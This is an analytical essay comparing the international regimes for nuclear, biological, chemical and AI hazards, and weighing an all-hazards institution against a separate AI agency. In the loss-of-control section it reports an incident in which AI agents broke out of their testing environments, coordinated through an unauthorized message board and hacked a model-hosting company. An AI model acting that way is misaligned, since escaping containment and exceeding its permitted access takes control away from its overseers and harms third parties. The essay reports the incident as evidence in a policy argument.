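# Should one international institution govern AI together with biological, nuclear and other catastrophic hazards?

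## The bodies that govern nuclear, biological and AI dangers today

Governments have built a separate international regime, meaning a set of treaties, organizations and habits, for nearly every technology they think could cause mass death. Nuclear weapons have a treaty and a large inspectorate in Vienna. Chemical weapons have a treaty and a smaller inspectorate in The Hague. Biological weapons have a treaty but no inspectors, and the World Health Organization (WHO) in Geneva deals with disease outbreaks whatever their origin. Artificial intelligence (AI), the newest of these subjects, has a scientific panel and a recurring conference at the United Nations, plus several national testing institutes, but no global body with inspection rights.

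Some of these dangers are catastrophic hazards, meaning sources of harm that could kill a large share of humanity or cripple civilization. They also overlap. An AI system that helps one biologist design a vaccine might help another design a pathogen, and specialists call such technology dual use. So some people want an all-hazards institution, a single body whose mandate covers several catastrophic hazards. Others want a new agency for AI alone. A third group would keep the existing regimes and link them through shared procedures, liaison staff or joint assessments. Choosing among these options requires some idea of what the existing bodies can do, because they can often do less than their names suggest.

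### Five jobs

An international body can assess risk by gathering evidence and telling governments how serious a danger is. It can set standards for handling dangerous materials or testing dangerous systems. It can verify commitments by collecting and judging evidence on whether parties keep them. It can respond to emergencies by sending advice, money or people. It can also share benefits, such as reactors, vaccines or computing power, so that countries that accept restrictions get something in return.

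The jobs need very different powers. A few dozen academics can write a risk assessment from published sources, but verification requires a legal right to enter other people's facilities, which states grant reluctantly and piecemeal.

### Nuclear weapons

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States may keep their nuclear weapons for now but must negotiate towards disarmament. All other parties promise never to acquire any, and get access to civil nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The treaty has no staff of its own and relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, for verification. The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology and also applies safeguards, which use accounting, surveillance and inspection to detect the diversion of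 nuclear material to weapons.

The IAEA works by consent. Its founding rule allows it to apply safeguards when the parties to an arrangement request them, or when a state requests them for its own activities, according to a safeguards document reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* explains that NPT parties without nuclear weapons sign comprehensive agreements covering all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary offer agreements, and states outside the treaty accept safeguards only on particular items.

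The IAEA reports that it applied safeguards for 190 states in 2024, 182 of which had comprehensive agreements. Of those 182, 137 had also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The agency concluded for 75 of the 137 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material the state had declared, which is a much weaker finding because the state could still have a hidden plant. In the five nuclear-weapon states, the agency applied safeguards at selected facilities, and their agreements allow those governments to withdraw material from safeguards. The IAEA therefore has little control over the most powerful states, including the United States and China, where the leading AI companies are.

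Even under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, inspectors cannot enter a site that a government or a war has closed. In June 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board that inspectors had gone almost a year without access to the Iranian nuclear sites attacked in June 2025. The material at those sites included 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, which nobody had verified since the attacks, according to the IAEA (2026). The board can report such a case to the UN Security Council, but the agency can do little more.

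Verification is only part of the IAEA's work, and the agency already does all five jobs for one hazard. IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates verification €171.4 million of the €436.1 million operating budget for 2026, or 39 per cent. Nuclear safety and security get €42.8 million, and nuclear techniques for development get €48.5 million. A separate technical cooperation programme, worth about €129 million, helps members use nuclear technology. The agency also runs a round-the-clock emergency centre and a project on diseases that jump from animals to people. Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026) reports that Grossi praised cancer specialists and weapons inspectors in the same speech.

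The IAEA's weak point is its funding. Members kept the 2026 budget at the previous year's level in cash terms. nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) reports that the United States and China together account for 45 per cent of the annual budget, and both have been paying late. Grossi warned in June that the agency could not meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. A member more than two years in arrears loses its vote but faces no other penalty.

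### Biological weapons, chemical weapons and disease

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It reached 189 parties in 2025, according to CBW Events, a project that reports from the convention's meetings. The convention has no inspectorate to carry out routine checks. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) calls this gap fatal to enforcement. A state that suspects another of cheating may complain to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate an alleged attack.

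The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has an Implementation Support Unit of about four people. The unit organizes meetings and helps with paperwork, and the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) records its duty to provide the services that the group needs to convene. At one session in 2025, CBW Events named the unit's intern the unsung hero of the week for editing the draft report live on a screen while keeping track of proposed amendments to other proposed amendments.

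The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop them. An earlier negotiation on strengthening the convention halted this way, although a number of delegates wanted to continue. The 2025 BWC Meeting of States Parties could not adopt its programme of work. In August 2026 the current working group ended its ninth session with a brief procedural report (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026), while its substantive draft went through more revisions. A tenth session starts on 7 December, and a review conference is due in 2027. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that any new measures must also cover AI-enabled risks, but this would be difficult for parties that struggle to agree on a timetable.

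Chemical weapons may not belong on a list of catastrophic hazards, because killing a large share of humanity with them would be very hard, but they provide an example of a ban backed by inspections. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Its inspectors visit declared industrial plants, many of them private, and they oversaw the destruction of every declared stockpile, which was completed in 2023. The convention also allows challenge inspections, in which one party demands a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another. No party requested one in the convention's first 25 years, which suggests that states may leave a legal power unused when using it would cause them too much political harm.

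The WHO's International Health Regulations require 196 parties to report any event that might become an international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The director-general can then declare an emergency and issue recommendations, which governments may ignore. The WHO cannot send a team into a country without permission or punish a late report. In 2025 its members adopted a Pandemic Agreement but postponed the hardest issue, which was who hands over samples of dangerous pathogens and who gets the resulting vaccines. The WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) shows that they were still negotiating this in September 2026.

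### Artificial intelligence

The UN's AI bodies are barely a year old. In 2024 an advisory group proposed several, including a standards exchange and a small AI office, according to the United Nations. Governments went ahead with an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026), and it assesses evidence. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* reports the panel's June 2026 warning that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users".

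The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting, first held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. The next will be in New York in May 2027, according to United Nations in India's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. The Dialogue's main achievement so far is including 111 countries that had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Before it met, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed that it produce a common testing framework for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), with thresholds for disclosure. At the July meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking for common baselines and evaluation methods, according to the United Nations.

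National institutes do the actual testing of AI models. Several were set up around the time of the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed. *Dozens of Countries Declare Cooperation on AI* (Werner, 2023) lists the American one under its present name, CAISI. Unlike the UN, the institutes employ people who can test a model for dangerous abilities, but they mostly rely on developers to give them access. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which can demand information under EU law. Southeast Asian governments have started to pool their efforts, and Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* cites the region's AI Safety Network as an example for middle powers. At the session it covers, there was also a complaint that risk management across countries remains fragmented and non-binding.

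AI governance has some risk assessment and the beginnings of standards, but no international verification and no emergency service. The fifth job, benefit-sharing, consists mostly of proposals, such as the Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building that Guterres wants.

The bodies also differ enormously in size. The IAEA's staff total and inspector count below come from the agency itself. The figures for the OPCW, the BWC unit, the WHO and the British institute are rounded and mostly date from 2025, so they are best read as orders of magnitude.

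| Body | People | Money | May it inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | About 2,560, with a core of over 275 inspectors | €442.1m regular budget in 2026; €759m in all, of which €188m is still unfunded | Yes, under agreements with states |
| OPCW | About 500 | About €85m a year | Yes, under its convention |
| BWC support unit | About 4 | About $2m a year for the whole convention | No |
| WHO | About 7,000 after recent cuts | $4.2bn for 2026–27 | Only with the state's permission |
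| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | No membership dues of its own | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | About £66m a year | Tests models by agreement with companies |

### Where AI diplomacy stands

Government interest in AI risks has grown quickly. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) counts 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, up from three in 2017. On 23 November 2026, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, which Guterres closed by calling for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged states to develop the framework within a year and put independent, credible oversight in place.

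allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists the proposed framework's contents as shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise implement these measures. Guterres also wants more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Neither account reports him naming a body to oversee the models or proposing that it have the right to enter a laboratory.

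The call covers only AI, not nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, so supporters of an all-hazards institution cannot count it as an endorsement. Guterres treated the nuclear question separately in September, when he asked members to support the IAEA and provide predictable money for its technical cooperation fund.

There are reasons to doubt the timetable. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to run nearly all of the negotiation. In September 2026 President Trump brought together top technology executives to sign an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as focused mainly on self-regulation. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the G7 leaders' texts in June did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the group's own reporting scheme for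 AI developers. France is pushing a parallel track, the Paris Call for AI Security, signed by 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. President Macron wants market access to depend on accepting its principles.

The UN is also short of money. IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reports the abolition of 2,900 posts and nearly $1.6 billion in unpaid dues.

Rivals can still agree on something narrow. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, would hold authority over nuclear launches, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). That commitment covers both AI and nuclear weapons, and the two governments made it without any institution.

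### Four degrees of folding in

People who propose to "fold" AI into a wider institution can mean very different things by it. Four degrees are worth separating.

- A joint assessment office. One team of analysts studies several hazards and reports to every regime, while each regime keeps its own treaty and inspectors.
- A coordinating council above separate bodies. The heads of the IAEA, the OPCW, the WHO and some AI body sit together, with authority to set common priorities and settle overlaps. Legal powers stay where they are.
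- One shared inspectorate. A single corps of inspectors serves several treaties, and what its members may see at a given site depends on which treaty they are there for.
- A full merger under one treaty, with one membership, one governing board and one budget.

The joint office would need the least new law. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), is already a small version of something similar, and its subjects include nuclear weapons, chemical and biological weapons, and AI. Its researchers can publish, but they cannot compel anyone to show them anything. States have also accepted a single rule, Security Council Resolution 1540, that obliges them all to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. A full merger, however, would require states to reopen the NPT, which would give those that dislike their present obligations a chance to negotiate weaker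 ones.

An argument for or against merging AI governance with that of other hazards will often hold for one of these degrees and fail for another. If AI does make it much easier to build a biological weapon, AI specialists and biologists should be looking at the same evidence, which is a good argument for a joint assessment office. It does not follow that a person trained to measure uranium should inspect a data centre. Similarly, if the BWC's consensus rule spread to nuclear inspections, one hostile government could paralyse both, which is a serious objection to a single treaty but hardly one to a joint assessment office.

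## The case for one institution for all catastrophic hazards

Supporters of an all-hazards institution think that governments have divided the problem up wrongly. They argue that even if the IAEA were fully funded and the BWC had inspectors, nobody would be responsible for dangers that no treaty covers. No single author makes the whole argument, but several make parts of it, which together run roughly as follows.

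1. The hazards share causes, such as rivalry between states, and a body that works on one hazard leaves the causes alone.
2. The hazards interact. One can set off another, and a body with a single subject has no duty to follow the connection.
3. The present patchwork has gaps, above all for hazards that nobody has identified yet.
4. Measures against one hazard can make another worse, and only a body responsible for all of them would see these trade-offs.

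Supporters conclude that some institution should have a mandate covering every catastrophic hazard. But most of them want it to have less power than the phrase "one institution" suggests.

### Shared causes

In *Technological Revolutions and Global Governance*, Jamie Metzl, an American writer on biotechnology and AI, argues that pandemics, climate change, nuclear weapons and runaway AI are versions of one failure, which is that countries cannot act together even when they would all gain from it. Metzl compares working on the hazards one at a time to making a new vaccine for every strain of flu, and wants institutions that address what the hazards have in common, as a universal vaccine would target what all the strains share.

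In *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats*, Rumtin Sepasspour (2023) lists more specific causes: geopolitical competition, economic growth and technological advance. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas object to starting from a list of hazards, because they argue that a catastrophe could also grow out of social weaknesses that look harmless in isolation.

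These causes are real, but they are too remote for an agency to act on directly. No international body will end the rivalry between the United States and China. Existing treaties limit particular results of such rivalry, for example by having inspectors count uranium, and each hazard needs a different method. A flu vaccine can target a protein that is physically present in every strain. It is much less clear what a single institution could target in every catastrophic hazard.

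Metzl also argues that if the world deals with pandemics and climate change but not nuclear weapons, "we lose", which is an overstatement. Suppose, for illustration, that four independent hazards each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe this century. The chance of avoiding all four is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. Eliminating one hazard raises it to about 86 per cent, which would be an enormous achievement for an agency that handles only that hazard. Somebody should be working on each hazard, but four agencies could do that as well as one.

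### Interactions

If one hazard can trigger another, separate agencies look worse than a single institution, because each agency could do its own job well and still miss the chain of events.

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council had catalogued 302 hazards, from floods to pesticides. For *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked experts which of these could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe, and used 254 of the responses. The ten hazards that ranked highest included deadly pandemics, nuclear winter, volcanic gases and international armed conflict. Respondents also named climate change and AI, which were missing from the catalogue. The paper treats both as processes that amplify other hazards. It also describes how a war between states could become a nuclear exchange, after which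 smoke might block enough sunlight to starve up to 5 billion people.

The authors then list ten traits that the escalating hazards share, such as exponential growth, global reach and the capacity to overwhelm emergency services. They hope governments can organize around these traits, so that the same arrangements would also work for a hazard nobody predicted.

The survey is weak evidence for the list of ten hazards. The ten were chosen by the level of agreement among whoever answered about each hazard, and armed conflict reached 100 per cent on 26 answers. AI could not make the list, which includes harmful algal blooms, because it was not in the catalogue. The shared traits are also very general. A virus and a piece of malware both spread fast, but closing airports does not protect a computer network. The interactions between hazards are more convincing than the ranking. Separate research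 into climate and crops supports the chain from war to famine, and no existing treaty body is responsible for tracking the whole chain.

### Gaps in the patchwork

The most thorough evidence of gaps comes from *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), which reviews the treaties and organizations for eight groups of hazards. Rhodes and Kemp did the research in 2019, so parts of it are out of date.

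| Hazard | What governance covered | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Expert groups, voluntary principles | No international law on the most advanced systems |
| Pandemics, biological and chemical weapons | Human, animal and plant disease, accidents, weapons | No verification for the BWC; weak national capacity to contain outbreaks |
| Nuclear war | Many treaties on prevention; IAEA safeguards | Very little on coping with the aftermath |
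| Climate change | Science, emissions, adaptation | No plan for extreme warming or tipping points |
| Solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) | A ban on hostile use; a non-binding moratorium | Hardly any binding rules for civilian use |
| Asteroid impact | Detection, monitoring, research on deflection | Limited preparation for an actual impact |
| Super-volcanic eruption | Research networks | No global body in charge; no standard alert levels |
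| Unknown hazards | Scattered foresight exercises | Gaps throughout |

Rhodes and Kemp found no central body with the power to foresee global catastrophes or coordinate responses to them. This main conclusion still looks right, although governments have since filled a little of the gap in AI governance with the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue.

Governments have put far more effort into preventing global catastrophes than into coping with them afterwards. A nuclear war, a large asteroid impact and a super-eruption could all cool the planet and ruin harvests, and Rhodes and Kemp expect the effects to be very similar. The same food reserves would help in all three cases. But the nuclear treaties largely leave out famine, the volcano networks mostly do research, and the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) concentrates on ordinary natural disasters. The need to prepare for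 famine is probably the best evidence for an all-hazards institution, because it is a concrete task shared by all three hazards and no existing institution is responsible for it.

A single institution could also cover hazards that no one has thought of yet, for which no one can propose a specialized agency. Rhodes and Kemp would put general preparedness ahead of trying to identify such hazards, partly because it would also help with known ones. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) adds that slow diplomatic negotiation is poorly suited to fast, decentralized innovation in dual-use science. A body that already had authority over new hazards could start work without waiting for a new treaty. However, states are unlikely to let it inspect whatever it decides is dangerous, so an open-ended mandate is much more plausible for research and emergency planning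 than for verification.

The survey also contains evidence against a single institution. The regime protecting the ozone layer, its great success story, has a narrow subject and restricts trade with countries that stay out. Rhodes and Kemp found that the UN Environment Programme, which has a broad mandate to coordinate environmental treaties, often struggled because it lacked resources.

### Trade-offs

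Some actions reduce one danger and increase another, and an agency with only one subject has a strong incentive to count the benefits in its own field and leave the harms to other agencies. Nuclear power reduces carbon emissions but puts more nuclear material into circulation. Publishing the genome of a dangerous virus helps vaccine developers but might also help someone who wants to make the virus. Solar geoengineering could limit climate change while creating a planetary hazard of its own.

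Funding raises the same difficulty. No international body decides whether another $100 million would do more good in disease surveillance or in AI testing. National governments make such choices in their own budgets, though often without realizing it. An all-hazards institution could at least compare the benefits of spending on different hazards.

A single institution might not be able to rank the hazards. Rhodes and Kemp wanted more information on whether anyone could compare different areas of catastrophic risk governance, and on what basis. RAND, an American research organization, has covered six hazards in a single assessment, but describing hazards side by side is easier than ranking them. An institution that ranked them badly could move money away from the most important danger, and it would have more influence than any of today's bodies.

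### How much integration the proposals involve

None of these authors proposes merging the IAEA, the OPCW and the WHO.

In *The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)*, Bressler and Alstott (2023) propose a joint assessment office. It would be modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose volunteer experts summarize research for governments, but would cover only risks that could cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilization. It would not have to seek consensus, and its reports would show where experts disagree. One working group might write about particular hazards in a common format, so that readers could compare nuclear war with AI, while another covered shared subjects such as forecasting. Each participating country would have one delegate. A policy recommendation would pass with the support of 90 per cent of delegates, so a single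 hostile government could not block it, whereas one can under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC).

The panel would not do original research or carry out inspections, so it would be cheap and fairly easy for governments to accept. Its recommendations might be too cautious, since most governments would have to approve them. Politicians who resent international experts could also attack it, as they have attacked the IPCC.

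Stauffer and colleagues call for joint analysis and planning among the organizations responsible, and think the central parts of national governments should probably take charge. They also write that no single institution has the legitimacy to act independently on a global scale, which makes it harder to cite them in favour of a merger. According to the Global Governance Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, the Global Challenges Foundation also doubts that any one institution could deal with these risks alone. In *Conclusion*, Foundation staff Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape blame fragmented institutions for leaving humanity exposed, but they propose stronger cooperation and a more adaptive system.

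Rhodes and Kemp are similarly cautious. At the end of their chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, they recommend a closer look at where different areas of governance conflict. If action on one hazard turns out to worsen another, they think a coordination body for the whole UN system "could be a useful resource".

Sepasspour treats the subject at greater length in *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, a report for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. The report criticizes governments for making policy for one risk at a time, which misses measures that would reduce several at once. The term "all-hazards" is already used in emergency management, where a city might write one plan for evacuation and shelter instead of separate plans for floods and fires. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Sepasspour and Courtney Tee again argued against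 managing global threats separately. A government could adopt this approach without amending any treaty, so it fits a joint assessment office or linked regimes at least as well as a larger institution.

Metzl goes furthest, proposing that every country appoint one coordinator for global challenges and that a new UN body coordinate their work. The body would also run regular crisis exercises, grade each country's preparedness every year and coordinate emergency responses. In practice, this body would be a coordinating council with a large staff. Yet Metzl also wants new institutions for AI and synthetic biology, and doubts that one universal system could or should regulate engineered biology.

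The arguments so far support a joint assessment office well, a coordinating council to some extent, and a shared inspectorate or a full merger very little. Governments could not agree on a powerful authority even for atomic energy alone when the United States proposed one in the Baruch Plan of 1946. The case for the stronger forms has to rest on two more general arguments, about cost and bargaining.

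### Economies of scope

Economies of scope are savings made when one organization does several tasks more cheaply than separate ones would. If C(a) is the cost of doing task a alone, C(b) the cost of doing task b alone, and C(a,b) the cost of doing both in one organization, the condition is:

C(a,b) < C(a) + C(b)

Suppose three institutions each cost 100 to run, of which 20 pays for services they could share, such as translation, data centres and a personnel department. Separately, they cost 300. A merged institution would pay 20 for one set of shared services and 80 for each of the three sets of specialist work, or 260 in total, saving 40. But people in a larger organization also spend more time coordinating with one another, reconciling rules and waiting for approval, as merged national agencies have found. The merger saves money only if this added coordination costs less than 40.

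The real bodies are also very unequal in size, which makes the likely saving smaller. If we keep the invented assumption that a fifth of each budget is shareable, and the IAEA's existing services could support all three bodies, absorbing the OPCW would save about €17 million a year and absorbing the BWC less than half a million. The total is about 3 per cent of the combined regular budgets, before coordination costs, so merging the existing bodies to save money does not look like a good idea.

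The argument is stronger for resources that don't exist yet. If nuclear, biological and AI inspectors will all need secure computers and people who can test AI models, governments could save money by paying for these once instead of three times. Even then, separate organizations could share them by contract.

### Bargaining across subjects

In issue linkage, states trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another. Suppose a deal on AI inspections would leave country A worse off by 2 and country B better off by 5, while a deal on sharing vaccines would leave A better off by 4 and B worse off by 1. Each deal alone would be refused by the country it leaves worse off. If the deals are combined, A gains 2 and B gains 4, so both can sign. The NPT's exchange of civil technology for a promise not to acquire weapons is a trade of this kind. An all-hazards institution could let states make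 such trades across hazards, perhaps offering computing power in return for samples of dangerous pathogens.

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), the political scientists Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal conjecture that institutions will cover more issues when they have many members with varied interests, when the members disagree about how to divide the gains, and when each has a strong temptation to cheat. Members with varied interests have more to trade. A longer agenda lets a country that loses on one issue gain on another. A country that cheats has more to lose if the other members can respond on several issues.

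This describes catastrophic hazards fairly well, because nearly 200 states have a stake in them and a secret weapons programme can be very tempting. But members would have to be willing to carry out their threats. Nobody would want to stop inspecting a country's uranium because it had cheated on AI, since this would make everyone less safe. Members might instead withhold reactors, vaccines or computing power, so linkage gives the institution more leverage over countries that need these things than over the United States or China.

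Linkage also lets one dispute block everything else. For example, the unfinished talks on pathogen samples and vaccines have kept countries from signing any part of the WHO's Pandemic Agreement. The risk grows quickly as more subjects are added. If four separate negotiations each had an 80 per cent chance of success, independently of one another, they would produce 3.2 agreements on average. A single package that needed all four to succeed would have only a 41 per cent chance and would produce 1.6 on average. To match the separate talks, linkage would have to raise the package's chance to 80 per cent, which is a large increase to expect from including vaccines and computing power in the deal.

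Negotiators could let each part of the treaty enter into force separately, so that a dispute over AI inspections would not delay rules on pathogens. But countries could then accept only the parts they liked, which would undo the trades that justified the package.

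## The case for a separate international AI agency

Negotiating about AI alone is the simplest way to stop a dispute over pathogens from delaying rules on AI. Supporters of a separate AI agency also think AI differs from the older hazards in ways that call for a different kind of institution. Their position has more political support than the all-hazards one, including from some presidents and prime ministers.

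### Why AI might need its own body

Brookings cites the UN scientific panel's estimate that the capacity of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, doubles every four to seven months in software work. The parties to the NPT and the BWC review their treaties about every five years. If that trend held for five years, capacity would grow by a factor of between 380 and 33,000 from one review to the next. A treaty that named particular models or tests would be obsolete well before anyone could amend it.

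This is a good argument for letting an agency's technical staff update its rules without a diplomatic conference, but a weaker one for an agency that handles only AI. An all-hazards body with majority voting could act faster than an AI agency that needed consensus. Founding an agency also takes time. President Eisenhower proposed what became the IAEA in 1953, four years before it opened, and comprehensive safeguards came only with the NPT.

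Loss of control, in which an AI system does things that its developers did not intend and cannot stop, is a better reason for separation. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by Joris de Mooij for the Center on International Cooperation, describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments in July 2026, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nuclear safeguards are meant to catch governments that lie about their nuclear material, but a developer that loses control of a model may have declared everything truthfully and misunderstood what it had built. The nearest parallel is an accidental leak from a biological laboratory, and no international body inspects for that, apart from WHO visits to the two laboratories that keep smallpox. Judging whether a company understands its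 own model is a job for AI researchers, who might have little influence in an organization run by nuclear diplomats.

A new agency would also avoid the BWC's consensus rule and the argument over Iran's uranium. But AI already has disputes of its own. At the Security Council in September 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against major powers using their lead in AI for "digital hegemony", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The founders of an AI agency could choose its voting rules, but they would still have to deal with the rivalry between its most important members.

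### The statement of September 2026

The most prominent endorsement so far is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), organized by President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway. The Finnish president's announcement of 21 September, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), counted 22 leaders from 20 countries. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission. The signatories, which include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, make three demands.

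1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution".

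The possible institution would have three functions: setting standards, enabling verification and convening states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. "Enabling" verification could mean sending inspectors or only publishing methods for governments to use themselves. The signatories do not specify the thresholds or what states should do once convened. Because the institution is meant to build on existing mechanisms, someone who prefers linked regimes could also sign without much discomfort.

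The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, but not all of them seem hostile. Stanciuc reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker his own global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency next year. Britain and Norway also agreed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in November, which covers international governance.

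Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway also signed France's Paris Call in November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The framework would cover both loss of control and misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. "Competent national authorities" would oversee developers. The French and Canadian texts differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among its priorities, but the word does not appear in the same sentence of the Canadian version.

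### From a single laboratory to a modest agency

Earlier proposals for an international AI body were much more radical. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would have been the only laboratory in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Member states would have jointly supported MAGIC, shared the benefits and enforced a moratorium on everyone else. The moratorium would not have covered narrower AI systems.

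MAGIC was attractive because a single laboratory would have had no rivals to race against, and governments would have had only one site to guard. But whoever controlled it would have had extraordinary power, and there would have been no rival laboratory to notice its mistakes. The MAGIC proposal did not address how to get governments to agree to the moratorium. Since then, companies in several countries have built far more capable models, so a moratorium today would mean closing down large existing businesses, and the proposal is now mainly of historical interest.

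Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, ask for much less. Both sat on the advisory group that the UN set up in 2023. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, July 2026), they proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency to deal with four problems: AI is developing faster than governments can legislate, countries are regulating it in different directions, companies ask for trust while resisting outside scrutiny, and a few countries may capture most of the benefits.

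The agency would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments strengthen their regulators and provide a forum for sharing information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. It would build on the network of national AI institutes, which already compares testing methods. It might begin as a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions and companies, without a universal treaty.

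A separate AI agency is achievable, and it would especially help poorer countries, most of which cannot test a frontier model themselves. Chesterman and Hall insist that voluntary commitments cannot replace public authority, but the agency they describe would have very little authority over any company, and they do not mention a right to inspect. Their coalition is also still small. Of the eight countries they name as likely builders of the agency, only Germany and Singapore had signed the September statement when it appeared. They also mention the Gulf states, two of which had signed.

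### What an "IAEA for AI" would copy

People who want a stronger agency usually point to the IAEA. OpenAI's leaders did so in 2023, when they suggested an authority that could inspect AI projects above some threshold of capability or compute. In July 2026, however, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for something looser, which Chesterman and Hall describe as a US-led forum of governments and experts. The nuclear comparison is still popular elsewhere. In September, AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that a candidate to succeed Guterres had drawn it.

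Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. The ideas they borrow include an international body that oversees the riskiest work and control of a scarce physical input, with advanced chips taking the place of uranium and plutonium. Whether inspectors could track chips or model weights is a separate and difficult question. Some works also borrow the nuclear bargain. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", proposes that member states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and withhold essential inputs from countries that stay out.

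Critics reject the comparison for several reasons, which Hatz also lists. One of these critics is Rumtin Sepasspour, who favours the all-hazards approach. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect. Private companies do much of the research, and the technology is developing quickly and unpredictably. Experts also disagree about how dangerous it is.

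The breadth of AI is not a decisive objection, because the IAEA also oversees a technology with many peaceful uses, and an AI agency could confine itself to the few most capable models. The disagreement about AI's danger is a more serious objection. When the IAEA opened, it was already clear what an atomic bomb could do, so inspectors could concentrate on locating nuclear material. An AI agency would have to establish whether each new model was dangerous before anyone could decide how to respond, and the developer would often dispute the finding.

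Hatz replies to the critics that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where they differ, because we can also learn from explaining why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is fair, but it supports studying nuclear history more than it supports creating an IAEA for AI.

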